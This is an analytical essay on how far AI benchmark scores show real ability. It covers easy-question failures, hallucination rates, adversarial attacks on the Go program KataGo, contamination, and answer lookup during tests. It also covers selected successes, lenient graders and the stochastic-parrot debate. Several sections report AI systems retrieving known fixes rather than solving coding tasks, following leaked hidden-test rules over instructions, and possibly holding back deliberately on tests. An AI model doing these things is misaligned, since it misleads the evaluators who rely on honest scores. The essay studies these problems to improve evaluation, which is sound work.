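*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests some of the ordinary abilities that professional exams assume. It has 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Each original had to be easy to explain, solvable without special knowledge and embarrassing for a leading model to get wrong. At least one of five models also had to fail it at least once in four attempts.

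The five best of the 18 models tested were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to answer every variant in a family correctly across repeated attempts. The best of them scored 92.4% on this stricter measure, and *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra. At least one of the weaker models scored 18.6% on it.

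These results probably overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already failed. An exam full of eight-digit multiplications could make people look just as incapable. Kelly and colleagues also chose tasks that most people can complete, but a typical person might not complete every variant every time, so a fair comparison would hold people to the same rule as the models.

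The kinds of mistakes models make are more informative than the total. Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) lists the two largest groups as misjudging position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Only 58% of the questions include an image, so models made at least about twice as many mistakes per image question as per text question. More time to reason also helped much less on visual questions than on text questions.

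*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested only three people, who averaged 96.1% on 85 visual puzzles, such as counting the separate regions in a drawing. GPT-5.5 scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. People solve such puzzles by looking back at the picture repeatedly, and the models may have no good substitute for that. Newer models have replaced both, but *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 questions on visual tasks that people find easy, still found consistent weaknesses in November. These weaknesses don't extend to all visual tasks, since several models in the HumanVQA study beat people who had unlimited time to look at each picture.

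A small error rate matters more in long tasks. If a task has $n$ steps, the system gets each one right with probability $p$, errors are independent and a single error ruins the result, then the probability of success is

$$P = p^n$$

At 98% per step, twenty steps succeed 67% of the time.

| Right on each step | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 67% | 13% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

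A small improvement on a benchmark, from 98% to 99.9%, makes a model about seven times as likely to finish a hundred-step task, assuming that its accuracy on each step matches its benchmark score and that errors are independent.

Real tasks usually leave more room for error than the formula assumes. A model, like a programmer, can see a test fail and fix the mistake. If it catches and repairs half of its errors, 98% accuracy per step becomes 99%. Errors also tend to cluster. In Humanity's First Exam, even two attempts at each of four variants would require eight correct answers, and a model that was right 97% of the time with independent errors would get all eight only 78% of the time. The leading models score 85.8%, so their mistakes are probably concentrated in certain families. A model may therefore do better than the formula predicts on a task that avoids those families, but fail almost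 every time on one that depends on them.

### Knowing when not to answer

Most exams give no credit for "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing. AA-Omniscience, a test from Artificial Analysis, also measures how often a model guesses when it should have declined. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those where it admitted it didn't know.

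The firm's November 2026 article, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its October article, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The leading models differ much less in how much they know than in this rate.

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right, not among all the answers it gives. Suppose one model knows the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest. It gives 236 wrong answers, so 28% of its answers are false. Another model knows only 450 but has a rate of 4%. It gives 22 wrong answers, which is under 5% of its answers. The first model would score much higher on an ordinary exam, but a hospital that couldn't check the answers would probably prefer the second.

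Even an intelligent model may guess when it doesn't know the answer. In a brainstorming session a wrong suggestion does little harm, and a developer may train a model to attempt every question because users dislike refusals. But if a model states its guesses as confidently as its knowledge, even when the user has asked it to say when it is unsure, either it cannot tell the two apart or it learned in training not to show the difference. In both cases, its knowledge is less useful to people than its accuracy suggests.

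### Go programs that lose to amateurs

A system can also perform very well on average and still have a weakness that someone can exploit at will. A clear example is KataGo, a freely available Go program that is much stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it. The attacker could play KataGo as often as needed and use KataGo's own evaluation of positions. In the later version of the study, the attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength.

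The attacker was weak enough at Go that ordinary amateurs could beat it. It won by getting KataGo to build a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounding the ring from outside. KataGo didn't respond to the threat until it was too late to save the ring. The method also worked against other strong programs, which suggests that the fault was not unique to KataGo. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

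In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences against this weakness. One trained KataGo on positions from the known attack, another repeatedly trained it against new attackers, and the third replaced its neural network with one of a different design. Some of the defended programs coped well with the old attack. The defences made an exploit harder to find, but when the researchers trained new attackers against each defended program, those attackers still won most of their games, including 91% against one program.

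Go has exact rules, a clear winner and an unlimited supply of practice games. If developers cannot remove such weaknesses from a Go program, high average scores in law or medicine are poor evidence that a language model has none. The case doesn't show that KataGo is worse than people at Go, because nobody has trained an opponent on millions of games against a human champion, and nobody knows what weaknesses it would find. A champion would very likely stop falling for the same trick after a few losses, whereas KataGo could not learn from its defeats until its developers retrained it. A finished program's win rate doesn't measure this ability to learn.

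### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue that people should expect this mixture of brilliance and blunders. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and it is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. A system can be good at one kind of goal and bad at another, and there is no single correct way to list these kinds of goals or weight them. One reasonable formula might therefore score a system's general intelligence at 3.56, while an equally reasonable one might give a very different number.

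Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" because people know which abilities usually go together. If a colleague can prove a hard theorem, you can safely assume that she can count mugs. That assumption fails for AI systems, whose intelligence is "strange" because they have a different structure and history. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a bizarre mistake does not show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't show that people lack it. An excellent result on one kind of test, such as an IQ test, is likewise no evidence of broad ability. They would drop the usual sequence of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence, and expect people to keep some advantages over even very capable machines.

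Artificial Analysis's October index combines nine benchmarks, and six models each led at least one. Kimi K3.1 Pro came first on a coding benchmark, although it scored 46 overall and the leader scored 58.

The best reply is that superintelligence doesn't require a single scale. Bostrom's definition compares a system with people one domain at a time. Suppose the system scores $a_i$ in domain $i$ and people score $h_i$. If $a_i > h_i$ in every domain, then

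$$\sum_i w_i a_i > \sum_i w_i h_i$$

for any weights $w_i$ that are not negative and not all zero. People who disagree completely about the importance of music and mathematics would still agree that the system is ahead.

The weights given to different domains matter only when a system leads in some and trails in others, and even then they often matter little. If a system leads by 0.2 in 19 domains and trails by 0.6 in the last, anyone who gives the last domain less than a quarter of the total weight should still put the system ahead overall. So Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that nobody can rank every pair of minds, but this doesn't make superintelligence meaningless or impossible to test.

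This reply still depends on an agreed list of domains, and it doesn't show that any existing system has such a lead. If people keep some important advantages, as predicted, a system could be very capable without ever meeting the definition.

The comparison with optical illusions is less convincing for the visual failures described above, because illusions rarely stop people from achieving anything. A system that can't reliably count objects or follow a path in a picture will fail at many ordinary goals, which makes it less intelligent in those environments by Chilson and Schwitzgebel's own definition. A single counting error is weak evidence, but near-total failure across 17 kinds of visual task is the sort of broad evidence they ask for.

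### How much of the claim the scores support

The scores show that leading models outperform any individual at answering closed academic questions across many subjects, however one weights the subjects. The margin in breadth is large enough that "greatly exceeds" is fair. The models also outperform any individual at research-level mathematics with definite answers. People who still call these systems mediocre at everything are wrong about a large and important part of intellectual work.

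The scores don't show this for "virtually all domains of interest", because neither exam covers management, negotiation, teaching or the choice of research problems. The visual results show that at least one important ability was well below the human level in 2026. On HLE, specialists answering in their own fields might still match or beat the models, but nobody can measure the difference until those specialists take an exam with a reliable answer key.

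FrontierMath Tier 4 also can no longer measure improvement. Two systems could both score 98% even if one were only as capable as a good mathematics professor and the other could settle any open question in the field.

A superintelligent system would almost certainly do well on these exams, so a very low score would be strong evidence against a claim of superintelligence. A high score is weaker evidence for one, because a system with superb recall and calculation but ordinary judgement would also do well. To tell the two apart, an evaluator needs tasks such as finding a result that nobody knows or running a project for months.

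## Ruling out leaked answers, outside help and selected successes

A high score is evidence of ability only if a model without the ability would probably have scored lower. Suppose an evaluator suspects that a model has seen the answers to a test. Before looking at any results, the evaluator puts the odds at 1 to 9 that the model has the ability in question and not just a memory of the answers. A model with the ability would get a high score with probability 0.9, and a model that only remembers answers would get one with probability 0.6. When the high score arrives, the evaluator multiplies the old odds by the ratio of those probabilities:

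$$\frac{1}{9} \times \frac{0.9}{0.6} = \frac{1}{6}$$

The chance that the ability is real has risen only from 10% to about 14%. If someone wrote the questions after the model's training ended, memory is much less use, and a model that relied on it might get a high score with probability 0.1. The same score then gives even odds:

$$\frac{1}{9} \times \frac{0.9}{0.1} = 1$$

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes this effect for individual questions. The more a question has circulated, the less it distinguishes strong models from weak ones.

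Even odds are weak support for a claim of superintelligence. A second fresh test with the same probabilities would raise them to 9 to 1, provided that whatever might have spoiled the first test didn't also spoil the second. The calculation also considers only one explanation other than ability, and there are several. The developer may have trained the model for that particular test, the model may have looked up the answers or had help from a person, the result may be the best of many attempts, or the grader may have been too generous.

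### Test questions in the training data

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It lets a model recall answers it could not have worked out. A contaminated model should do worse on new questions of the same kind than on the test itself, and it may be able to recite test questions that are not in its prompt.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which have had little training beyond text prediction, for recitation of benchmark questions. Each model received a few solved examples and one test question, and could keep writing after its answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, answered a question from the programming benchmark HumanEval, then wrote out the next four in order, with their official solutions and a misspelling of "example" from the original. Over many runs, it reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval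 and 80.1% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A DeepSeek model reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and 0.8% of GSM8K.

When every recited question counted as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which moved it from first of the four models to last. The DeepSeek model lost 1.5 points.

This adjustment is very harsh. ERNIE recited 85.4% of the questions in OpenBookQA, a science benchmark, and its score there fell from 98.6% to 14.2%. But it got about 97% of the remaining 14.6% of questions right, almost the same as on the questions it could recite. Perhaps it could have answered most of the recited questions without having seen them, or perhaps it had seen the others too and remembered their answers without the exact wording. Recitation proves that a model has seen a test, but it doesn't show how much that raised the model's score.

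New questions are better for measuring the effect of leaked answers. In *CoEval* (2026), a very small model memorised 200 public science questions and then scored 100% on them, while the much more capable GPT-4o-mini scored 84.5%. On 100 fresh questions, the small model scored 74% and GPT-4o-mini 81%. With so few questions, that 7-point gap could be luck, but the small model's 26-point drop is far too large to be explained that way.

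Altering a known question takes less work than writing a new one. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes an audit by Schaeffer and Räuker of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, on command-line tasks with hidden tests. In 23.3% of its attempts, the model stated rules that appeared only in those tests. Its predecessor never did. When the auditors edited a task to contradict such a rule, the model kept following the rule. Guessing might explain how the model knew a rule, but it hardly explains why the model followed the rule instead of its instructions.

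Badly written questions can also expose contamination. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from public software projects, and a model passes if its repair satisfies tests it cannot see. Some of those tests require the repair to use a specific name that the task never mentions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the company had judged almost impossible. On one task, the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the required name from the software's later release notes. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could each reproduce the official repair or the task's wording for at least some tasks. An evaluator could plant a few impossible tasks, since a model without access to the answers would nearly always fail them.

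The safest fresh questions are those that nobody has answered. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) selected 68 open conjectures from a website of problems posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. No complete solution existed for a model to memorise, although the ideas needed for one might already have been in print. Once someone solves a conjecture, the solution can enter the training data of later models, so evaluators will have to drop that conjecture when testing those models.

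### Training aimed at one test

A developer can raise a model's score on a test without using the test questions. It can train the model on thousands of similar generated tasks, on the required answer format and on the kinds of answers the grader scores highly. The model may gain some skill this way, but the skill is narrow, so its score should rise on that test without a matching rise on other tests of the same ability.

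In May 2026, VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported such a comparison. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, but zero on the newly written DeepSWE. GPT-5.5 led the new test with 70%. The article suggests that some mid-tier models had been scoring too high on the older benchmark, which may be true, but a harder test would also push weaker models towards zero.

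By November, DeepSWE had itself become the familiar test. MaxxBench changed the requirements or starting code in 89 of its tasks. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Both models lost about the same amount, which could mean that both had been trained for the test or that the changes made the tasks harder. To find out which, an evaluator needs experienced programmers, or a model whose developer had never seen the original benchmark, to try both versions. If they do equally well on both, the models' losses probably come from training for the test.

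A developer can run the same check on its own work. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes how the company, which builds coding models, became suspicious when its model's score jumped on one benchmark but not on others. The test files contained each project's later history, and the model had learned to find the official fix there.

### Answers found during the test

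A model with web access can look up answers during a test. If it does, its logs should show visits to pages that contain the answers, and its score should fall when it works offline. Public coding benchmarks are especially vulnerable because programmers have already published fixes for the bugs. Forecasting tests leak similarly when a search returns news from after the event.

Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes tests by the company behind the coding tool Cursor. An automated auditor read the logs of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro and judged that in 63% of the successful attempts the model had retrieved the known repair instead of working it out. After Cursor removed the projects' later history and blocked most of the web, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%,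 while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) also treats scores without the later history as the cleaner measure of repair ability.

If Opus 4.8 had been unable to solve any of the bugs whose repairs it looked up, its score would have fallen to about 32%. So it could evidently solve most of those bugs without looking up the repairs, although it may have remembered some from training, which blocking the web would not prevent.

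*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found an even weaker link between exposure to leaked answers and score. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 medical exam questions. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without it.

Turning off search also prevents legitimate research, so the drop in score can overstate how much leaked answers helped. On MedXpertQA, a set of 2,450 difficult medical questions, another system scored 40.6% with search and 28.5% without. According to Wang and colleagues' detector, the system had come across the explicit answer to only 23 questions. Even if the detector missed a few, most of the 12-point gain must have come from something else, presumably legitimate research.

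A more precise test is to leave web access on and block only the pages that give away answers. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. Anthropic flagged 11 answers, blocked the pages responsible and ran those questions again. The model still got eight right, and its overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

### Help from people

Someone can contribute a great deal to an AI system's result without writing any of it, by picking a promising problem, suggesting a method, pointing out a mistake or throwing away bad drafts. A system that depended on this help should do much worse alone, or with a user who doesn't know the subject. To check for such help, an evaluator needs the complete record of prompts and replies, and preferably a second run without the helper.

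The mathematician Terence Tao complained in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that much of the public evidence on AI in mathematics leaves out how much people helped, how many attempts the system made and how much computing it used. However, volunteers keep a register of AI work on Erdős problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counted 116 entries there for collaborations with significant human involvement and 57 for AI working essentially alone.

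Even when the work is carefully recorded, people can disagree about how much an AI system did on its own. In January 2026 Kevin Barreto announced that Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, had proved Erdős problem 728. Some people thought its second proof had used a human's mathematical observation. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) explains that this was a misunderstanding, and that Tao vouched for the system's autonomy. The problem's published wording had also been vague, and nobody was sure what Erdős had meant. Deciding which version to prove is also a contribution, though much smaller than finding the proof.

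A project called First Proof avoids most of these disputes because its design deals with leaked answers, coaching and unreported failures. Mathematicians supply ten research problems that they have solved but whose solutions have never appeared online. In the second round, as Adamczewski and Bloom describe, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves, and expert referees graded the proofs without knowing which system had written them. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. That total combines the results of all four systems, so the best single system may have solved fewer.

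### Success by many attempts

Suppose a system has a 2% chance of solving a problem each time it tries. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts, each with probability $p$, is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If a system has a $p = 0.02$ chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $N = 200$ attempts is $1 - 0.98^{200}$, or about 98%. A developer that publishes only a successful attempt makes a system that fails 49 times in 50 look reliable. A developer can also select across problems. If the system tries 200 different problems once each, with the same 2% chance on each, it will solve about four of them, and the developer may announce only those four.

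Success rates this low are realistic. In January 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* described a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems that showed a success rate of 1% to 2%. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia solved four open problems by itself in a study of 700 problems. The low success rate doesn't make those four proofs less correct, but anyone who hears only about them will badly overestimate the system's chances on the next problem.

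If luck and selection explain a success, the system will usually fail when it tries the same problem again. Adamczewski and Bloom fixed their list of 68 conjectures in advance, reported every result and repeated many of the attempts. GPT-6 Astra had to write each proof for the proof checker Lean, with no human help and no network access. With one attempt per conjecture and a limit of $300 each, it resolved two, at a total cost of about $20,000. Four other models resolved none. Further attempts, many with larger budgets, brought GPT-6 Astra's total to five, and the whole effort cost more than $220,000.

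The results for each conjecture are more informative than the totals. GPT-6 Astra resolved one conjecture in all six attempts, another in all four, a third in two out of four and the last two in one out of three each. If every attempt at every conjecture had the same 3% chance of success, six successes in a row would be practically impossible. The system can evidently solve a couple of these problems dependably, a few more sometimes and the rest rarely or never, which the 3% average doesn't show. The failures are less conclusive because most of the other 63 conjectures had between two and five completed attempts, and a system with a 20% chance per attempt would still fail five times in a row about a third of the time.

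### When a search counts as ability

A system that needs 200 attempts to solve a problem is not suspicious in itself, provided that its developer reports the resources they used and the system can recognise which attempt worked. Mathematicians also try many approaches that fail, and a chess program examines millions of positions before it moves, yet people still treat the move as its own.

The second condition is easy to overlook. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) distinguishes the chance that at least one of a system's attempts is correct from the chance that the system picks out a correct one. If a mathematician has to read 200 drafts to find the correct proof, the mathematician has done a large part of the work. A system that can check each draft with the proof checker Lean doesn't need that reader and can stop at the first proof that passes.

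Most subjects have no checker as reliable as Lean. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and also a share $f$ of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct is then

$$\frac{p}{p+f(1-p)}$$

This follows from the acceptance rates in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026). If $p$ and $f$ are both 2%, just over half of the accepted answers are correct. More attempts produce more accepted answers but don't change this proportion. The proportion falls as problems get harder, because $p$ falls while the checker keeps accepting wrong answers. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts examined mathematical answers that an automatic checker had accepted. They found that 28% of the answers that took a model two attempts were wrong, rising to 49% for those that took five to eight.

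The cost matters because a team of specialists would need the same budget for a fair comparison. GPT-6 Astra's five results cost an average of about $44,000 each, compared with $10,000 each for the two in the first run. That may be cheap for problems that mathematicians have worked on for decades.

### Graders who reward good writing

When no program can check an answer, a person or another model has to grade it. A grader who can't follow every step may judge an answer by how competent it sounds, and language models write fluently even when they are wrong. To test whether this explains a system's high marks, the evaluator can slip in polished answers with known errors and see whether they also get high marks.

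*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) describes what was in effect such a test. GPT-5 judged 48 attempted proofs of two hard problems from the 2025 US mathematical olympiad. All 48 contained critical errors. GPT-5 rejected 41 but accepted the other seven. Showing it a correct solution didn't stop it from accepting flawed proofs, and neither did taking the majority of five judgements.

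Other studies found similar errors. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that 80% of the 20 largest disagreements between an automated grader and human experts involved sophisticated-looking proofs with fundamental logical errors. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, accepted a proof only if three models all passed it. About one in seven of the accepted proofs still failed by the human graders' standard.

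*QEDBENCH* (2026) included some false statements, so the best response was to refuse to prove them. Human graders gave zero to invented proofs of one such statement, while model graders rewarded them. In another problem, one model grader took marks off a solver that had noticed the error, though it called the solver's insight "superior to the flawed problem statement".

AI-written proofs can also be hard for human referees to check. Tao warns that such a proof can be "too slickly written", making the routine and hard steps look equally easy. A human author's awkward paragraph often shows a referee where to slow down. Without such signs, the referee has to check everything with the same care or ask for a version that Lean can verify.

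Fluent prose doesn't affect the tests that grade computer code, but these tests can also be too lenient. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 submitted repairs, and the five leading systems lost an average of 14.56 percentage points. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken, and withdrew the company's earlier recommendation to use it. Some of the faults let incomplete repairs pass, but more of them cause correct repairs to fail. A system that solves the tasks honestly should therefore lose quite a few points on this benchmark, so the 87.1% that Opus 4.8 scored with web access looks too high and the 73.0% looks more believable.

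A low score can also mislead if a system deliberately holds back or its testers set it up badly. For example, the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT models scored 4% to 25% higher with OpenAI's own coding software than with a bare command line.

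## Whether a statistical model of human text can surpass its authors

A common objection to claims of superintelligence is that a language model is only a statistical model of human text. That description fits the prediction stage of training, but whether it limits what the model can do depends on which of three claims the objector is making.

One claim is that the model recombines passages it has stored. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) described a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms it has observed", using probabilities but "without any reference to meaning". They called such a system a stochastic parrot ("stochastic" means partly random). They argued that the text isn't based on an intent to communicate or a model of the world, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener,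 and that readers supply the coherence themselves. If this is right, a model should do well on problems that resemble its training text, and its performance should fall towards chance on problems that don't.

Some people also claim that an imitator can't be better than the people it imitates. When Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against this in 2023, a reader commented that skilled Google engineers had made the claim in conversation. They reasoned that the internet is at a human level, so a network trained on it can't exceed that level, however large it is. If they were right, models' scores would level off near those of the best human authors.

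The remaining claim, that the model performs without understanding, alone implies nothing about how well it will score. The philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following rules from a library of books. Searle assumed the answers were good and argued that the person still understood none of the Chinese. Since Bostrom's definition concerns performance, only the claims about recombination and a human ceiling are alternatives to superintelligence as explanations of what a model can do.

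### The octopus and the bear

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) define meaning as the relation between an expression and what its speaker intends to communicate, and understanding as working out that intention from the expression. They argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn this relation, because the text contains only the expressions. They also predict that a sufficiently sensitive test would expose this failure.

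Bender and Koller's main illustration is a story about two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the replies from statistical patterns alone. Then it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well. But when the other islander describes a catapult for coconuts and asks for suggestions, the octopus can only send the kind of praise that followed similar messages in the past. She later writes that a bear is chasing her and that she has only some sticks. The octopus can't help her, because it has never seen a bear or a stick.

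Bender and Koller asked GPT-2, a 2019 model, the bear question, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice. This suggests that text contains far more usable information than the octopus story allows for, though it doesn't refute the argument about meaning. The octopus overheard two people, whereas a language model learns from billions of pages, including survival manuals and accounts of bear attacks. The argument also covers only systems trained solely to predict text, and most leading models now learn from images and from tasks with checkable results as well.

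Bender has since made a more sweeping claim. According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she told an audience that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared it to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random stock answers. Taken literally, this is false, because GPT-6 Astra proved the same open Erdős conjecture in all six attempts, and the proof checker Lean accepted the proofs. Perhaps she meant that the prediction stage of training rewards plausible text whether or not it is true. That is a fair description of the training, but it concerns why a model is right rather than how often.

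The recombination claim had better support when Bender and Koller wrote. They cite a study that tested BERT, an earlier language model, on reasoning about arguments. BERT did surprisingly well until researchers added examples that negated part of each original, so that particular words no longer indicated the answer. Its accuracy then fell to chance. On another test, BERT relied on how many words two sentences shared, and it scored well below chance on examples designed so that shared words pointed to the wrong answer.

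Changing a problem so that shortcuts fail is still a good way to test for stitching. Today's models also lose points on changed problems, but far fewer than earlier models did. The two Chinese models that lost points on MaxxBench's changed programming tasks still solved more than 60% of them.

The claim also needs to specify how small the stored pieces can be. If they can be single words, the claim applies to Shakespeare too. If they have to be sentences or whole solutions, the claim conflicts with evidence from chess. Most positions after about the sixteenth move occur only once, even in a very large collection of games, yet a model trained only on written lists of moves can continue from new positions with legal and reasonable moves.

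### What researchers find inside the models

Interpretability researchers study the numbers that a model computes between its input and its output, partly to find out whether it represents the subject of the text or only patterns in the wording.

Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. They trained a second program, called a probe, to work out from the network's internal numbers which discs were on which squares. The probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% for an untrained network.

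A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also edited the network's internal numbers to change a disc's colour. Its predictions then mostly fitted the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced it. In another test, they removed every game that began with a particular move, almost a quarter of the training data. The network still nearly always chose legal moves in such games, whereas a program that stitched together stored games should have failed.

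Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found something similar in a full-sized language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). They asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Before it answered "Austin", activity representing Texas appeared inside it. When the researchers replaced this activity with the pattern for California, the model answered "Sacramento". It had evidently combined two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, since a stored sentence about Dallas would not have led to Sacramento.

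When the language model that Lindsey and colleagues studied added 36 and 59, it estimated the rough size of the sum along one path and calculated the last digit along another. Asked how it had done this, it described carrying the one, as schoolbooks do. The model had a method of its own but gave an explanation that came from human text. Lindsey and colleagues also warned that their tools gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

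Other experiments found internal models that were badly wrong. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks on turn-by-turn records of taxi journeys in New York. The networks gave valid directions almost every time. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map that the directions implied, it contained impossible streets that passed over others. Closing 1% of the streets reduced one network's accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%, because it could not plan detours.

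In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of simulated planets, and it predicted them accurately. When they trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers implied a nonsensical law that changed from one sample to another. Isaac Newton also started from orbits, but his law of gravity covers tides and falling apples too. A system can therefore make very accurate predictions in a subject and still lack the kind of model that would help it with a new problem in that subject.

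These were small networks trained for one purpose, and nobody knows how often the largest models have similar faults. The evidence rules out a system that only joins stored passages. It is consistent with a system whose internal models are real but have gaps and errors, which would also explain why a model can answer a hard question and then fail on a slight variation of it.

### Chess models that outplay everyone they learned from

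Chess is a clean test of whether a model can surpass the people it imitates, because every player has a rating. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on games from Lichess, a free chess website. Each model saw only games by players rated below a cutoff of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models learned to predict the next character in a written list of moves, and were given no ratings, board or rules. Zhang and colleagues call it transcendence when such a model outperforms everyone it imitates.

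Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, 100 at each of three strengths. A model lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries. The models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. A player with a 500-point advantage should score about 95% against the weaker opponent, so the model capped at 1000 was far better than anyone in its training data. The model capped at 1500 did not surpass the players it was trained on. All three took the same test, so an overly generous test would not explain the difference.

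The two successful models surpassed their sources only when Zhang and colleagues set a control called temperature very low. A language model gives a probability to every possible continuation, and temperature determines how strongly the choice favours the likeliest. If $p(y)$ is the model's probability for move $y$ and $\tau$ is the temperature, the usual rule is

$$p_\tau(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/\tau}}$$

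At a temperature of $\tau = 1$, the model chooses each move as often as the people did. Suppose players find the best move in a position 60% of the time and make eight different errors 5% of the time each. At $\tau = 0.5$, the model plays the best move about 95% of the time. At 0.001, the lowest setting Zhang and colleagues used, it does so almost every time. Lowering $\tau$ acts like a vote among the players, in which each of the scattered errors gets too few votes to win.

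Without this step, imitation really does have a ceiling in the simplest case. If $k$ players contribute equally to the data for every position, a model that copies their mixture of moves has an average quality of

$$R_{\text{model}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_i \le \max_i R_i$$

where $R_i$ is the average quality of player $i$'s moves. An average can't exceed its largest member. With a low temperature, though, even a single teacher can be enough. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can surpass one player who knows the best move but sometimes plays at random.

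Voting makes play worse when most players make the same mistake. Suppose 55% of players choose the same bad move, 35% find the best move and the other 10% choose various other moves. A model that copies these proportions finds the best move 35% of the time, while one that always picks the most common move makes the mistake every time. Language models may well have learned many such mistakes, since Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk found that when models answer multiple-choice questions incorrectly, they often pick the wrong answer most common among students.

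This probably explains why the model capped at 1500 did not improve on its sources. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random blunders, but that a 1500 player doesn't resemble a careless 2000 player. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, moves did vary less in the data with the higher cap. Most of these positions came from openings and endgames, so the comparison provides little evidence about the middle of the game.

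The gains were also far smaller than in the invented example. Zhang and colleagues analysed 100 games in which the model capped at 1000 played the weakest of the three Stockfish settings. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The average chance of winning rose only from 37.8% to 40.0%, with much larger gains in a few positions, mainly because the model stopped blundering at critical moments.

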